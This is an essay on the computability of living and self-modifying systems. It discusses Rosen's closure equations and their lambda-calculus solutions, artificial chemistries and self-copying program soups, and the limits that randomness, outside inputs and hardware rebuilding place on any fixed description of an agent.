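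This is still a practical problem. Kauffman and Roli note that we can estimate our error when we predict a chaotic system because we know the possible outcomes. If we don't know them, we can't assign probabilities to them. The shop's owner might estimate the chance that the agent orders too many screws, but not the chance of something she has never thought of. *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* combines this view with a testable theory of how life began, so on its account we can explain the start of life in advance but can't deduce its later evolution.

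### Can an algorithm improvise?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use the argument against artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the full range of abilities that general intelligence involves. They make three main assumptions:

1. An algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of categories, called its ontology. It can combine these in new ways but can't go beyond them.
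2. No fixed ontology contains every property that could make an object useful.
3. General intelligence requires finding new uses, for example by plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

This view implies that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Its proponents compare an algorithm's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which fit together only in certain ways. With sticky tape and a cutter, we could make pieces of any shape and join them however we liked, so we could no longer list the possible parts.

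Roli and colleagues describe a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. A planning program can solve this if it already has three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners; such corners break breakable things; and coconuts are breakable. Without these facts, the robot can only try things at random. It may bump into the block and record that it is hard, but it can't tell that hardness matters and that moving the block to the left doesn't. Several properties have to work together before the coconut opens, so the robot can't tell whether it is making progress. They call its search "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

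The search could take a very long time, but this doesn't show that it must fail. If the robot happens to crack the coconut and stores what it did, it can repeat the action. Roli and colleagues would object that the robot's designers chose its goal and gave it a way to recognise success. But that objection is about where goals come from, and the robot would still have found a use that nobody had listed.

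They reply similarly about deep learning that neural networks can find patterns nobody expected, but the ontology is there "implicitly" because designers choose the data and the training objective. But if everything a program ever does was implicit in how it started, the first assumption is true by definition and no discovery could disprove it. Language models readily suggest uses for an engine block that nobody programmed into them. To test the claim, someone would have to say in advance which uses are implicit in a model's training, and then see whether the model finds any others.

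The level at which we look for the categories also matters. The shop agent's interpreter has categories for characters and instructions but none for rain, yet the agent's policy file can mention rain.

Roli and colleagues claim that inputs entirely determine what an AI system does, so that nothing comes from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that a language model's trained weights and the text it is working with are a history of this kind, and that "historicity" seems to mean "memory". The reply is fair, and it also applies to the shop agent, whose edits from months ago can change how it responds to the same sales figures.

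In their conclusion, Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They say we can always extend a model to include a new behaviour but will never finish. The agent described earlier, which kept adding axioms, also never finished, yet a single program generated all its additions. An endless series of extensions therefore rules out a fixed description only if no fixed program produces the series.

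### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, ask how an organism decides what to pay attention to. They distinguish "small worlds", in which every problem is well defined, from the "large world" that organisms live in. They argue that algorithms exist only in small worlds, while an organism must first turn a vague situation into a definite problem, which they call relevance realization. For example, different properties of water are relevant to a porpoise and to a single-celled paramecium. The porpoise needs a streamlined body, while the paramecium has to drill through water as if it were a thick syrup.

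They give four reasons why no algorithm can fully capture this process:

1. The features that might be relevant in a situation are indefinite, so nobody can list them as a set.
2. Relevant features have nothing in common that would identify them, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment.
3. We can't say in advance how the relevant features are related, so we can't infer one from another.
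4. An algorithm that searches for relevant features needs to know where to search. Working that out is another search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end.

Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a rule. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can mimic parts of the process, but they think programs will always leave something out.

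The first three are good reasons to doubt that a complete theory of relevance is possible. But organisms don't have such a theory either. They only have to notice enough of what matters, and they often get it wrong. A program could do the same without being able to identify every relevant feature in every situation.

The series of searches must also stop somewhere in organisms, and Jaeger and colleagues explain how it stops in bacteria. A bacterium inherits the habit of swimming towards food and away from poison, which evolved over many generations of trial and error, so it doesn't have to search for what is relevant. A program can also start with habits and change them by trial and error.

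Jaeger and colleagues also use Jaeger's earlier argument that a program has no goals of its own, and infer that nothing matters to it. Jaeger has continued to defend the general view. The show notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) describe the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. But the argument about goals depends on self-maintenance, not on whether anyone can list the relevant features. The shop agent could learn that rain affects sales even if nothing matters to it.

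Jaeger and colleagues also reject the common picture of evolution as a search through a huge but fixed space of possibilities. They prefer Kauffman's idea of the *adjacent possible*, everything that could happen next given the present state of the world. Each step changes what is possible at the next. The shop agent's options change in a similar way. Once its policy mentions the weather forecast, a small edit can make it order more screws before a storm, whereas on the first day the same change would have required several new lines. The description "any finite text" covered both policies from the beginning, but the owner could not tell from it which one the agent could easily reach.

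## Can a loop in which every part makes the others be computed?

In Rosen's three equations, metabolism $f$, repair $\Phi$ and the products $B$ make one another, and only the food $A$ comes from outside. A computer can run such a loop, because many sets of three programs satisfy the equations, including one that takes four lines of Python. Rosen's defenders reply that a program can satisfy the equations without having the organisation of a living thing.

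### Functions that take functions

Each of $f$, $\Phi$ and $B$ must be both a function and the input or output of another function. The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church devised in the early 1930s, is a convenient language for this. It computes exactly the functions that Turing machines compute, and the programming language LISP is a version of it.

The expression $\lambda x.M$ stands for the function that takes an input $x$ and returns $M$. For example, $\lambda x.x+1$ adds one to a number. To apply a function, we write the input after it and put that input in place of $x$, so $(\lambda x.x+1)5$ becomes $5+1$. A function with two inputs takes them one at a time. For instance, the function

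$$K=\lambda x.\lambda y.x$$

takes $x$ and returns a new function, which takes $y$, ignores it and returns $x$. So $Kab=a$ for any $a$ and $b$.

A function can take any expression as its input, including itself, and $xx$ means $x$ applied to $x$. This makes it possible to write the *fixed-point operator*:

$$Y=\lambda y.(\lambda x.y(xx))(\lambda x.y(xx)).$$

For any function $M$, it gives a solution to the equation $f=Mf$, namely $f=YM$. To see why, put $M$ in place of $y$:

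$$YM=(\lambda x.M(xx))(\lambda x.M(xx)).$$

The function on the left takes the one on the right as its $x$. The result is $M$ applied to $(\lambda x.M(xx))(\lambda x.M(xx))$, which is $YM$ again, so $YM=M(YM)$. The same expression is used once as a function and once as data, much like the stored text in the Python program that prints itself.

### A solution that never finishes

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, wrote Rosen's equations in this language:

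$$fA=B,\qquad \Phi B=f,\qquad Bf=\Phi.$$

If we replace $\Phi$ in the second equation by $Bf$, and then $B$ by $fA$, only $f$ and the food remain:

$$f=((fA)f)(fA).$$

Now let $G=\lambda x.((xA)x)(xA)$. The equation becomes $f=Gf$, which $Y$ can solve:

$$f=YG,\qquad B=fA,\qquad \Phi=Bf.$$

So $f$ is a program that writes $B$, which writes $\Phi$, which writes $f$. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming".

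However, a computer evaluating this $f$ never finishes. Since $f$ equals $((fA)f)(fA)$, the computer first has to evaluate the function at the far left, which is $f$ again. Replacing that $f$ with its definition makes the expression longer but still leaves $f$ at the far left. Applying $f$ to its food, $A$, doesn't help, because $fA$ also begins with $f$.

Mossio and colleagues point out that a computation can run forever and still be computable, as an operating system does. But an operating system does useful things as it runs, while this $f$ never produces anything. They also call the solution "mathematically optimal", in the technical sense that it is the least defined solution in Dana Scott's models of the lambda calculus. Here that solution is undefined everywhere, and so are the corresponding $B$ and $\Phi$. Scott's models therefore don't distinguish between metabolism, repair and products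 here.

### A solution that finishes

A better solution uses the function $K$:

$$B=K,\qquad f=\lambda a.K,\qquad \Phi=Kf.$$

We can check the equations by hand:

| Equation | Check |
|---|---|
| $fA=B$ | $f$ returns $K$ for any input, and $B$ is $K$. |
| $\Phi B=f$ | $\Phi B$ is $KfB$, and $K$ returns the first of its two inputs, $f$. |
| $Bf=\Phi$ | $Bf$ is $Kf$, which is how we defined $\Phi$. |

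Python can check them too:

```python
K = lambda x: lambda y: x
f = lambda food: K
B = f("food")
Phi = B(f)
print(Phi(B) is f)
```

The second line defines $f$, the third makes $B$ from the food, and the fourth makes $\Phi$ from $f$. The last line prints `True`, because applying $\Phi$ to $B$ gives back the original $f$.

Here $f$, $B$ and $\Phi$ all return an answer for every input, so this solution is computable even if only programs that always halt count as computable. That also answers a possible defence of Rosen. He called a function simulable only if a Turing machine halts with the right result after finitely many steps, and Mossio and colleagues suggest that his proof might therefore be correct under this narrower definition of computable.

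In the proof itself, Rosen used a different third equation, $fB=\Phi$, so that $f$ makes both the products and the repair process. Mossio and colleagues also solve this version with $Y$, but it again has a solution whose computation finishes. If $B=K$ and $f=\lambda a.K$ as before, and $\Phi$ is also $K$, then $fA$ and $fB$ are both $K$, and $\Phi B$ is $KK$, which equals $f$ because it ignores its input and returns $K$.

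These solutions are trivial because $f$ ignores the food. An organism that did this could live on anything. But it isn't hard to make $B$ depend on $A$. Let $E$ be a function that takes four inputs, ignores them all and returns $K$, and define

$$f=\lambda a.\lambda x.\lambda y.yEExa.$$

Now $B=fA=\lambda x.\lambda y.yEExA$, which contains the food, and $\Phi=Bf=\lambda y.yEEfA$. The remaining equation holds because $BEE$ works out to $K$, so $\Phi B=BEEfA=KfA=f$.

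None of these functions resembles the chemistry of a cell, and none wears out. They show only that the equations alone can't make organisms uncomputable, so if organisms are uncomputable, the reason must be something the equations leave out.

Mossio and colleagues also present their solution only as proof that computable solutions exist. They suggest looking for three LISP programs that each write the next and that biologists could recognise as parts of a cell. They would relax the equations to do this. In Rosen's third equation, metabolism is the raw material for repair. This is implausible if metabolism consists largely of enzymes and repair depends on nucleic acids such as DNA, because cells don't use enzymes as raw material for nucleic acids. The hardest program to write would be $B$, which has to represent the cell's whole network of reactions and also write $\Phi$.

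They think a full model of life might still not be computable, for example because step-by-step simulations don't accurately follow chaotic processes. But they accept that nobody has a formal argument for this, and in any case the loop would not be the reason.

### Is the loop impredicative?

Some of Rosen's defenders argue that the loop is impredicative, meaning that its definition refers to a collection that contains the thing being defined. Rosen wrote in his last book that "there is no algorithm for building something that is impredicative". Aloisius Louie developed this into a proof. *Rosen’s (M,R) System as an X-Machine* (Palmer, Williams and Gatherer, 2016) reports that Louie finds a set in Rosen's system that is a member of itself, and concludes from this that no Turing machine can compute the whole system in finite time.

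Mossio and colleagues reply that the loop isn't impredicative. The three equations define $f$, $\Phi$ and $B$ in terms of one another, but not in terms of a collection to which they belong. This is ordinary recursion, similar to a program that finds the factorial of 5 by calling itself to find the factorial of 4. A set that contains itself isn't necessarily impredicative either, since mathematicians have rebuilt a consistent theory of such sets without any impredicative definitions.

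Even if the loop were impredicative, it could still be computable. The best-known example is System F, a programming language that the logician Jean-Yves Girard devised. In System F, every program has a type, which specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. The program that returns its input unchanged has the type "for every type $X$, takes an $X$ and returns an $X$". This type is impredicative because "every type" includes the type we are defining, so the program can take itself as input, and it then returns itself.

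Every program in System F nevertheless halts, and the language can express every function that a strong theory of arithmetic can prove to halt on all inputs. A language can therefore allow impredicative definitions and still guarantee that every program halts, which is more than computability requires.

Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, two of Rosen's defenders, had argued that Rosen's systems are uncomputable because they are impredicative. In 2008 they changed their minds, writing that there is "no necessary connection" between impredicativity and uncomputability, as Mossio and colleagues note.

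### The dispute over Rosen's proof

A computable solution to the equations doesn't show where Rosen's proof went wrong, and critics have found fault with different steps. Landauer and Bellman (2002), in *Theoretical Biology*, concluded that the mathematics was incorrect and that Rosen's claims were unproven and in some cases false. Among other objections, they doubted that a product could be treated mathematically as a function that makes repair out of metabolism, which is how Rosen closes the loop. Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues answered in 2006 by constructing explicit examples.

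Siekmann thinks there was never anything to prove. We can choose any function that turns $f$ into $\Phi$ and let one of the products serve as its label, which settles the mathematical question. Rosen made the problem look difficult by insisting on a particular way of deriving the function, which he never used afterwards.

Chu and Ho objected in 2006 to the step in Rosen's proof where the parts of a machine have to divide without end. In the version of the equations Rosen used, $f$ has two jobs. Rosen assumed that every job in a machine belongs to an identifiable part, so $f$ must consist of two parts. Each part needs its own maker, so $\Phi$ must also consist of two parts, which need makers of their own, and so on.

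Chu and Ho reply that ordinary machines don't satisfy this assumption. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. With the right starting pattern, such a grid can contain a working Turing machine. If the machine is built in the left half of the grid, some cell there helps do its work, but that cell does nothing if the machine is built in the right half and the left half is blank. Whether a cell has a function therefore depends on the rest of the grid, not just on the cell. Rosen shows that organisms violate his assumption, but since machines violate it too, this doesn't distinguish organisms from machines.

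Louie declared this argument "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007), in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, list his three objections and answer them:

- Louie argued that there can't be a counterexample to something Rosen had proved. They reply that a correct counterexample would show that the proof was wrong, and that in any case they had only examined Rosen's own example of a machine.
- He objected to their definition of a mechanism. They reply that their argument uses only the part of the definition that he accepts.
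- He said that they had drawn Rosen's diagram incorrectly. They reply that it matches the one in *Life Itself*, and that their argument doesn't depend on its details.

These are good answers, although Chu and Ho admit that their original argument wasn't a formal proof. They tried to supply one in a second article, *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), which examines Rosen's premise that taking a mechanism apart is the exact reverse of putting it together. In their sense, taking a system apart means finding separate measurements that together identify its state, and putting one together means combining models of separate parts. They prove that these are never exact reverses of each other in a finite system with more than three states. For example, a lamp might be red or blue and also bright or dim. Its colour and brightness together identify its state, but they aren't two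 separate parts of the lamp.

The theorem depends on a questionable definition. To combine two parts, Chu and Ho pool the states of both in one set. But the state of a pair of switches consists of a state for each switch. Chu and Ho pointed out in their 2006 article that pooling the states of two particles would describe a system that contains one particle or the other, but not both. A defender of Rosen could therefore reject the theorem. The lamp example is still a problem for Rosen, who claimed that *every* way of analysing a mechanism splits it into parts.

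Chu and Ho conclude that Rosen's theorem might be true but remains unproven. This is fair, because errors in his proof don't show that a machine can have the organisation of a living thing.

### One machine or many

Other researchers have tried to build the loop instead of arguing about the proof. If Rosen was right that it can't be computed, and Letelier and colleagues were right that self-producing systems in Maturana and Varela's sense are a special case of Rosen's systems, then thirty years of computer models of self-production were models of something else.

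Palmer and colleagues try three designs. The first is a finite-state machine, which moves from one state to another in response to signals from outside. If the whole organism is one such machine, its catalysts have to be signals, because they trigger the changes, but also states, because the system makes them. The second design adds a memory that counts how often each catalyst has worked, but the catalysts still have to be both signals and states.

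The third design treats every molecule as a separate machine, and a table specifies what happens when two of them meet. When a food molecule meets a metabolic catalyst, for example, the food turns into a product and the catalyst's counter goes up by one. The catalyst dies after a fixed number of uses. Chance determines whether a new product becomes raw material or a catalyst. Each molecule now gets its signals from other molecules inside the system. Palmer and colleagues conclude that Rosen's system is a machine after all, although not the kind he had in mind.

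They think that these machines need to run in parallel. They estimate that 100 molecules with 13 possible states each have $10^{26}$ joint states, which a single processor would take more than 300 million years to go through. (The correct number is $13^{100}$, or about $10^{111}$.) But a simulation only has to follow one sequence of states, not visit every possible one. An ordinary computer can do this by repeatedly picking two molecules and looking up the result in the table. It may be clearer to describe the system as many machines, but a single Turing machine with a source of random numbers can simulate them all.

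López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) overlook this in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*. They apply the same design to an extended version of Rosen's system, in which separate instructions, somewhat like genes, specify what one of the makers makes. They call the result "hypercomputational", meaning that it can do things no Turing machine can. They reason that Rosen's loop is uncomputable and that communicating machines can represent it, so the machines must go beyond Turing's. But their tables contain only simple replacements and counters, which any programmer could turn into an ordinary program, so if these machines do represent the loop, the loop is computable.

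López-Díaz and colleagues also cite experiments in which chemical reactions acted as three kinds of automaton. One reaction, for instance, could recognise sequences in a simple formal language. All three kinds are weaker than a Turing machine, so these experiments don't support hypercomputation either.

Biologists have also simulated metabolic closure, in which a network produces all the catalysts it needs. *The essence of life revisited* (Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas, 2021) reports that calculations show self-organisation arising naturally from purely random effects. These simulations are closer to biology than the lambda calculus. According to López-Díaz and colleagues, Cárdenas and colleagues had objected that solutions in the lambda calculus may not correspond to anything in a cell.

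### The processor outside the loop

Louie's main reply is that such programs simulate Rosen's system but do not model it. Palmer and colleagues report that some of the people who wrote them agree. In the Python example, $f$ produces $B$, but Python and the computer's processor carry out every step. If the processor fails, none of $f$, $B$ and $\Phi$ can replace it. Mossio and colleagues concede this point. The only part of a Turing machine that makes anything is its reading head, and nobody has built a Turing machine that produces its own head. In that sense, they write, life is "definitely not computable".

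This makes no difference to capture by generation. A fixed program can produce every step of the loop, whatever it runs on, so Rosen's critics are right on this point.

Whether a model captures a system by structure depends on which causes it has to match. To explain Rosen's distinction, Palmer and colleagues count weather forecasting as simulation and calculating a rocket's path as true modelling, because the calculation uses the laws that govern the rocket. But the computer that calculates the path doesn't burn fuel, so its own physical causes differ from the rocket's. If the calculation is still a model because its equations match the causes of the rocket's motion, then a program can model a cell if its functions make one another in the same pattern as the cell's parts. By this standard, the critics can be right about structure too, although they would need a much more realistic program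 than the ones above.

Rosen's defenders can insist on a stricter standard for organisms, because they think making all its own makers is what distinguishes an organism from a rocket. No program that runs on an ordinary computer meets that standard, but this follows from computers being made in factories and doesn't require Rosen's theorem. Rosen's defenders need the theorem only for the further claim that no machine could ever maintain its own processor, which Rosen failed to prove.

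## Do new parts, chance, the environment or rebuilt hardware escape a fixed description?

A fixed program can run a loop of parts that make one another, but the processor it runs on still comes from a factory. An agent that could rebuild its own processor would not have that limit. An agent might also escape a fixed description by acquiring new kinds of parts, acting on random numbers or learning from its surroundings. In each case, one can try to keep the description complete by expanding it to include, for example, the random numbers or the laws of physics. But the shop's owner may then learn less about her agent from it.

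### Numbering every possible part

Kampis compared the parts of a component-system to LEGO structures. A program can number such structures from the smallest up and turn any number back into building instructions. The same method works for chains of amino acids, program texts and anything else made of finitely many pieces from a finite stock.

The parts of a component-system also act on one another. In *Self-Generating Systems* (1994), a chapter of *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel models this by treating each structure as a program too. When structure 12 acts on structure 85, the computer runs program 12 on the number 85, and the result $\varphi_{12}(85)$ is the number of a new structure. This rule covers every interaction, including those between structures that don't exist yet.

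Goertzel thought this still fell short of Kampis's definition, which requires that every possible structure can actually occur. He argued that a program without randomness would reach only some of them, so he added random errors, which give every structure at least a tiny chance of appearing. The errors aren't necessary, because a builder that works through the numbered list, taking each structure apart before starting the next, eventually builds every one.

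Whether a list of parts also lists their uses depends on what counts as a use. If a use is just an effect, such as one structure turning another into a third, the rule determines it, even if the effect depends on the surroundings, as in Kampis's virus example. A finite arrangement of structures also has a number, so the program can take the whole arrangement as input.

For Kauffman and Roli, though, a use is an effect that serves some purpose, such as wedging a door. The rule determines whether the door stays open, but it doesn't identify that effect as useful. If the owner can state the purpose as an exact test, a program can try one arrangement after another and list those that pass. By Rice's theorem, it can't always determine whether a given structure will ever pass. If she hasn't thought of the purpose, she has no test to run. The numbering therefore lists every state in advance, but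 not what each state is good for.

### An artificial chemistry

In the 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss built AlChemy, a computer model much like the system Goertzel describes. In *The Arrival of the Fittest* (1994), they pointed out that evolutionary theory is about genes, individuals and populations, so it has to assume that these already exist. AlChemy was their attempt to study how organisation could arise in the first place. Its "molecules" are expressions in the lambda calculus, each of which can act as a function or as the input to another.

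Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, reran the original code on modern computers. A typical run starts with 1,000 random expressions. The computer repeatedly picks two at random, applies the first to the second, adds the result to the mixture and removes a random expression to keep the total the same. Some calculations would never finish, and no program can identify all of these beforehand, so the computer stops any calculation that exceeds a set number of steps, such as 500, and leaves the mixture unchanged.

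The function $\lambda x.x$, which returns whatever it receives, spreads in this mixture because two copies that collide produce a third. To see what else could arise, Fontana and Buss also ran a version that discards any result identical to one of the two colliding expressions. In one such run by Mathis and colleagues, four expressions appeared within a few hundred collisions. By about 35,000 collisions, only those four remained, and they kept producing one another through 12 reactions.

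Someone who knew only these 12 reactions could describe the mixture from then on, but not how it began. The rules of the lambda calculus were available from the start and cover the whole run, but they aren't specific to these four expressions. The 12 reactions are more informative, but that description became available only after the organisation had formed.

Mathis and colleagues also got results that Fontana and Buss hadn't expected. Even when copying was allowed, some runs settled into mixtures of several hundred different expressions. Replacing 90% of a mixture with $\lambda x.x$ wiped out only a minority of them. But in 455 trials that combined pairs of these organisations, both were lost about 68% of the time, one took over about 27% of the time, and they coexisted only about 5% of the time, percentages that nobody could have worked out just by reading the rules.

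This also bears on Kampis's main example, a soup of reacting molecules. Mathis and colleagues prove that an extended AlChemy can reproduce the changes of state in any network of chemical reactions, though not how fast they happen. Someone still has to supply the reactions, so we still have to ask whether a fixed law determines them.

### Programs that start copying themselves

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with programs that can overwrite themselves and each other. The "soup" contains 131,072 programs, each of which starts as a random string of 64 bytes, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joins programs in pairs, runs each pair as one 128-byte program, and cuts it in half again. The instructions can change bytes anywhere in the pair. A step limit stops any program that would run forever. No program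 has a goal or receives a score.

In 40% of runs, programs that copy themselves onto their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so a copier present at the start was not the usual cause. Takeovers didn't require random mutation either. About half the runs had one with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, where the starting soup determined everything that followed.

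Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. The same Google team has since revised this. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) tested programs individually instead of waiting for self-copiers to take over the soup. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first self-copier appeared. Drawing whole programs at random took 29 million, but making half the bytes instructions cut this to 450,000, and a further small change to the mix of bytes cut it to 94,000.

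Interaction is therefore a rather poor way of finding self-copiers in this system, although they can't spread without it. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far copied pieces could combine into longer ones. Self-copiers no longer took over, but they still appeared, only a little more slowly unless the limit was very strict.

The description "any string of 64 bytes" covers all $2^{512}$ possible programs, including every self-copier, but we can't tell from it which of them will appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a universal language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copier they could write in it was 60 bytes, and a variant allowed one of 25 bytes. Either could take over a soup if somebody put it there, but no self-copier arose from a random start in billions of executions. They don't yet have a theory that predicts which languages will produce self-copiers.

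Abramsky and colleagues point out that in most systems like these, the rules for mutation belong to the simulated physics and can't evolve. Some researchers have made these rules editable. EvoMachina, for example, has a mutator that changes other machines, and a "Mutator Mutator" that changes mutators and can change itself. Abramsky and colleagues think EvoMachina would probably never invent crossover, in which offspring combine the genes of two parents, because its simulated physics is too simple. They call for programming languages that can change as a system evolves. A universal interpreter can run any such language, but that doesn't mean a system will ever invent a useful new one.

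### Evolution that never runs out of novelty

Perhaps any process that keeps producing more complex things eventually escapes its original description. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) studied this for systems that follow a known, computable rule in an environment that also follows one. They call a state adapted if a sufficiently short program can compute the environment from it. A system shows *strong open-ended evolution* if, roughly, its adapted states keep getting more complex without large drops in complexity.

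They prove that no program can then compute when the adapted states will occur, even from a complete description of the system and its environment. This result depends on how they measure complexity. They count only the structured part of a description, so a random string gets a low score because it has no structure, even though it takes a long description.

Suppose a program could compute the time of the $n$th adapted state. The program and $n$ together would describe that time. The program's length is fixed as $n$ grows, and many values of $n$ have no pattern, so the times for those values have very little structure. The states at those times also have little structure, because one can compute the time from the state and the state from the time. The complexity of the adapted states therefore can't keep growing.

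This is a limit on capture by decision. The fixed rule still generates every state, adapted or not.

The theorem may also apply to fewer systems than it seems to. A search that tries every short program on every state, for longer and longer, will find infinitely many adapted states if infinitely many exist. But a corollary in the same paper rules out any program that finds infinitely many adapted states of a system with strong open-ended evolution. So no computable system in a computable environment can have strong open-ended evolution if all its adapted states count. The example that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give isn't computable. At each step, it finds the longest-running program that eventually halts among those within a certain number of edits, which requires solving the halting problem.

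### What random numbers add

If the shop agent drafts its edits with random numbers, a copy that receives the same numbers will make the same edits. This is easy to arrange in most software, where a formula computes the "random" numbers entirely from a starting number, called a seed. The owner can therefore account for the randomness by including the seed in her description.

Numbers from a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, have no seed, so her description can include only their probabilities. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin a limited number of times each week and always finishes its work. For given sales figures, a program can go through every possible series of tosses up to any week and calculate the exact probability of each history, but it can't predict which one will happen.

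If the coin tosses continue forever, the sequence they produce is almost certainly uncomputable. Each program prints at most one endless sequence, and the probability that the coin will match it is zero. Because we can number all the programs, we can add up these probabilities, and the total is still zero. Goertzel was therefore right that no program can predict everything a robot will do if it rebuilds itself with random errors.

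However, an uncomputable history doesn't give an agent the ability to solve uncomputable problems. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed that if a machine with a fair coin has any positive probability of computing a particular function correctly on all inputs, an ordinary machine can compute that function too. The coin does produce an uncomputable sequence, but a different one each time, and nobody can choose which.

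The proof replaces luck with a majority vote. Suppose a machine has one chance in a million of tossing a series that makes it compute the function $f$. By a theorem about probability, some finite series of opening tosses raises its chance of success to more than three quarters. We can build these opening tosses into an ordinary machine. For each input, this machine tries every possible continuation of the tosses, at greater and greater lengths, until continuations with a total probability of more than one half give the same answer. Only the correct answer can get this majority, and it eventually does.

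We may not know which opening tosses to write in, but the theorem requires only that such a machine exists. It assumes that the coin is fair, or at least has a bias that a program can compute. If the probability of heads were an uncomputable number, the agent could estimate its digits by tossing the coin many times and counting heads. The coin would then be an oracle, because its bias would supply information that no program can compute.

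### Inputs from the outside world

In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997), the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that Turing machines are a poor model of systems that interact with the world as they run. A Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts. The shop agent gets weekly sales figures that depend partly on its own earlier orders, since customers can't buy screws that are out of stock. Wegner called systems like this *interaction machines* and concluded that they can do more than Turing machines.

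He was right that the agent doesn't simply turn one input into one output. But a fixed description can also receive its inputs one at a time. Its rule takes the current files and this week's sales, and returns the new files and the next order. The owner can write this rule without knowing the sales in advance, but she needs them to find out what the agent will order. If she wants her description to predict orders without being given the sales, it has to include the customers and whatever affects them.

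The agent could solve an uncomputable problem if the outside world contained the answers. Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann developed a theory of this in *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001). They considered a series of machines, each inheriting the memory of the one before, as happens when people keep upgrading a computer. Such a series can do whatever an interactive Turing machine with *advice* can do. Advice is extra information that the machine receives at each stage of its work. It can't depend on the particular input, but it may be something no program could produce.

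For example, suppose the agent's manufacturer sends it one bit a week. In week $n$ the bit is 1 if program number $n$ halts when run on a blank tape, and 0 otherwise. The agent can then find out whether program $n$ halts by waiting until week $n$.

None of these weekly updates is remarkable by itself, since a one-line program could print its bit. The difficulty is in picking the right program every week, as when choosing between one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no".

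The answer therefore depends on where the upgrades come from. If the agent writes its own upgrades with an updater that runs on a fixed interpreter, and its inputs are computable, the whole series of upgrades is computable. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's machines can compute more than Turing machines only if something other than the agent chooses the upgrades in a way that no program could reproduce. We have no evidence that software companies choose upgrades this way.

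### Charging outside answers to their source

Lu has a theorem that separates what an agent gains by rewriting itself from what it gains from outside. Let $A$ be the source of answers the agent starts with, and let $E$ be an additional one. If every step of the agent's work, including its self-modification, is computable with access to both, then any yes-or-no problem $D$ that it solves satisfies

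$$D\le_T A\oplus E.$$

Here $A\oplus E$ is the two sources combined, and $D\le_T A\oplus E$ means that a Turing machine with access to both could solve $D$. If a machine with access to $A$ could compute $E$'s answers, then $E$ adds nothing and $D\le_T A$.

The agent's revisions don't extend this limit. A program that passes each question to $E$ and repeats the answer can solve everything $E$ can, without changing its code.

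The theorem also implies that a fixed, finite body of information, such as a textbook or a set of training data, doesn't enlarge the class of problems an agent could solve in principle, because a programmer could have written that information into the agent's code. Consulting a language model doesn't enlarge the class either if the model runs as ordinary software with a time limit on each reply, because its replies, including its mistakes, are then computable. Textbooks and language models are useful because they save an agent a lot of work, which the theorem doesn't measure.

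An agent can also need outside information when nothing uncomputable is involved. Lu imagines a person who privately chooses 0 or 1, and an agent that has to name the choice. If nothing the agent can observe depends on the choice, no amount of self-improvement will guarantee the right answer, but one truthful message will. The shop agent can't work out from its own files that a builder will come in on Tuesday for 40 boxes. Someone trying to predict an agent from its code is usually hindered more by not knowing its future inputs than by uncomputability.

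### When the agent can change its own processor

Kampis called all self-modification in software partial because the hardware stays fixed. A LISP program might rewrite its own text, then the LISP interpreter and then the operating system, but eventually it reaches the processor chip, which does what its makers built it to do.

He thought that component-systems have no such separation between software and hardware. In his 1991 book, he wrote that "the hardware defines the software and the software defines new hardware", a passage Goertzel quotes.

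Suppose the shop agent designs a faster processor, orders it from a factory and moves its files across. A fixed rule can still describe the agent, even though the old interpreter is no longer running. The new design is also a file, and a program on the old processor can simulate any digital chip from its design, though more slowly. The owner could have written this rule on the first day: "simulate the chip in the current design file, running the agent's other files." A new processor changes the design file but not the rule, much as the rule stayed the same when the agent got a new updater.

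Goertzel's example is a robot that repeatedly rebuilds its body, including its brain. Kampis had anticipated this comparison and replied that a robot's software is complete from the start, whereas a component-system's algorithm isn't stored in full anywhere. This is a real difference, but a system can follow a rule without storing it. In a cellular automaton, a machine's hardware and software are both patterns of cells, and the machine can rebuild either one. Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine of this kind. The rule for the cells and the starting pattern are a complete fixed description of it, even if no part of the machine contains the rule.

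Physical chips are harder to capture in a fixed model because they don't always behave as their designs imply. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. Some cells in the resulting circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held those cells at a constant value. They must have influenced the rest of the circuit in a way the wiring diagram didn't show.

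A simulation based on the diagram would therefore have got this circuit wrong, even though the circuit obeyed the laws of physics. An agent that selects its new hardware by trial and error could end up with circuits like this one, and the rule about design files would then fail.

### A fixed law is only part of a model

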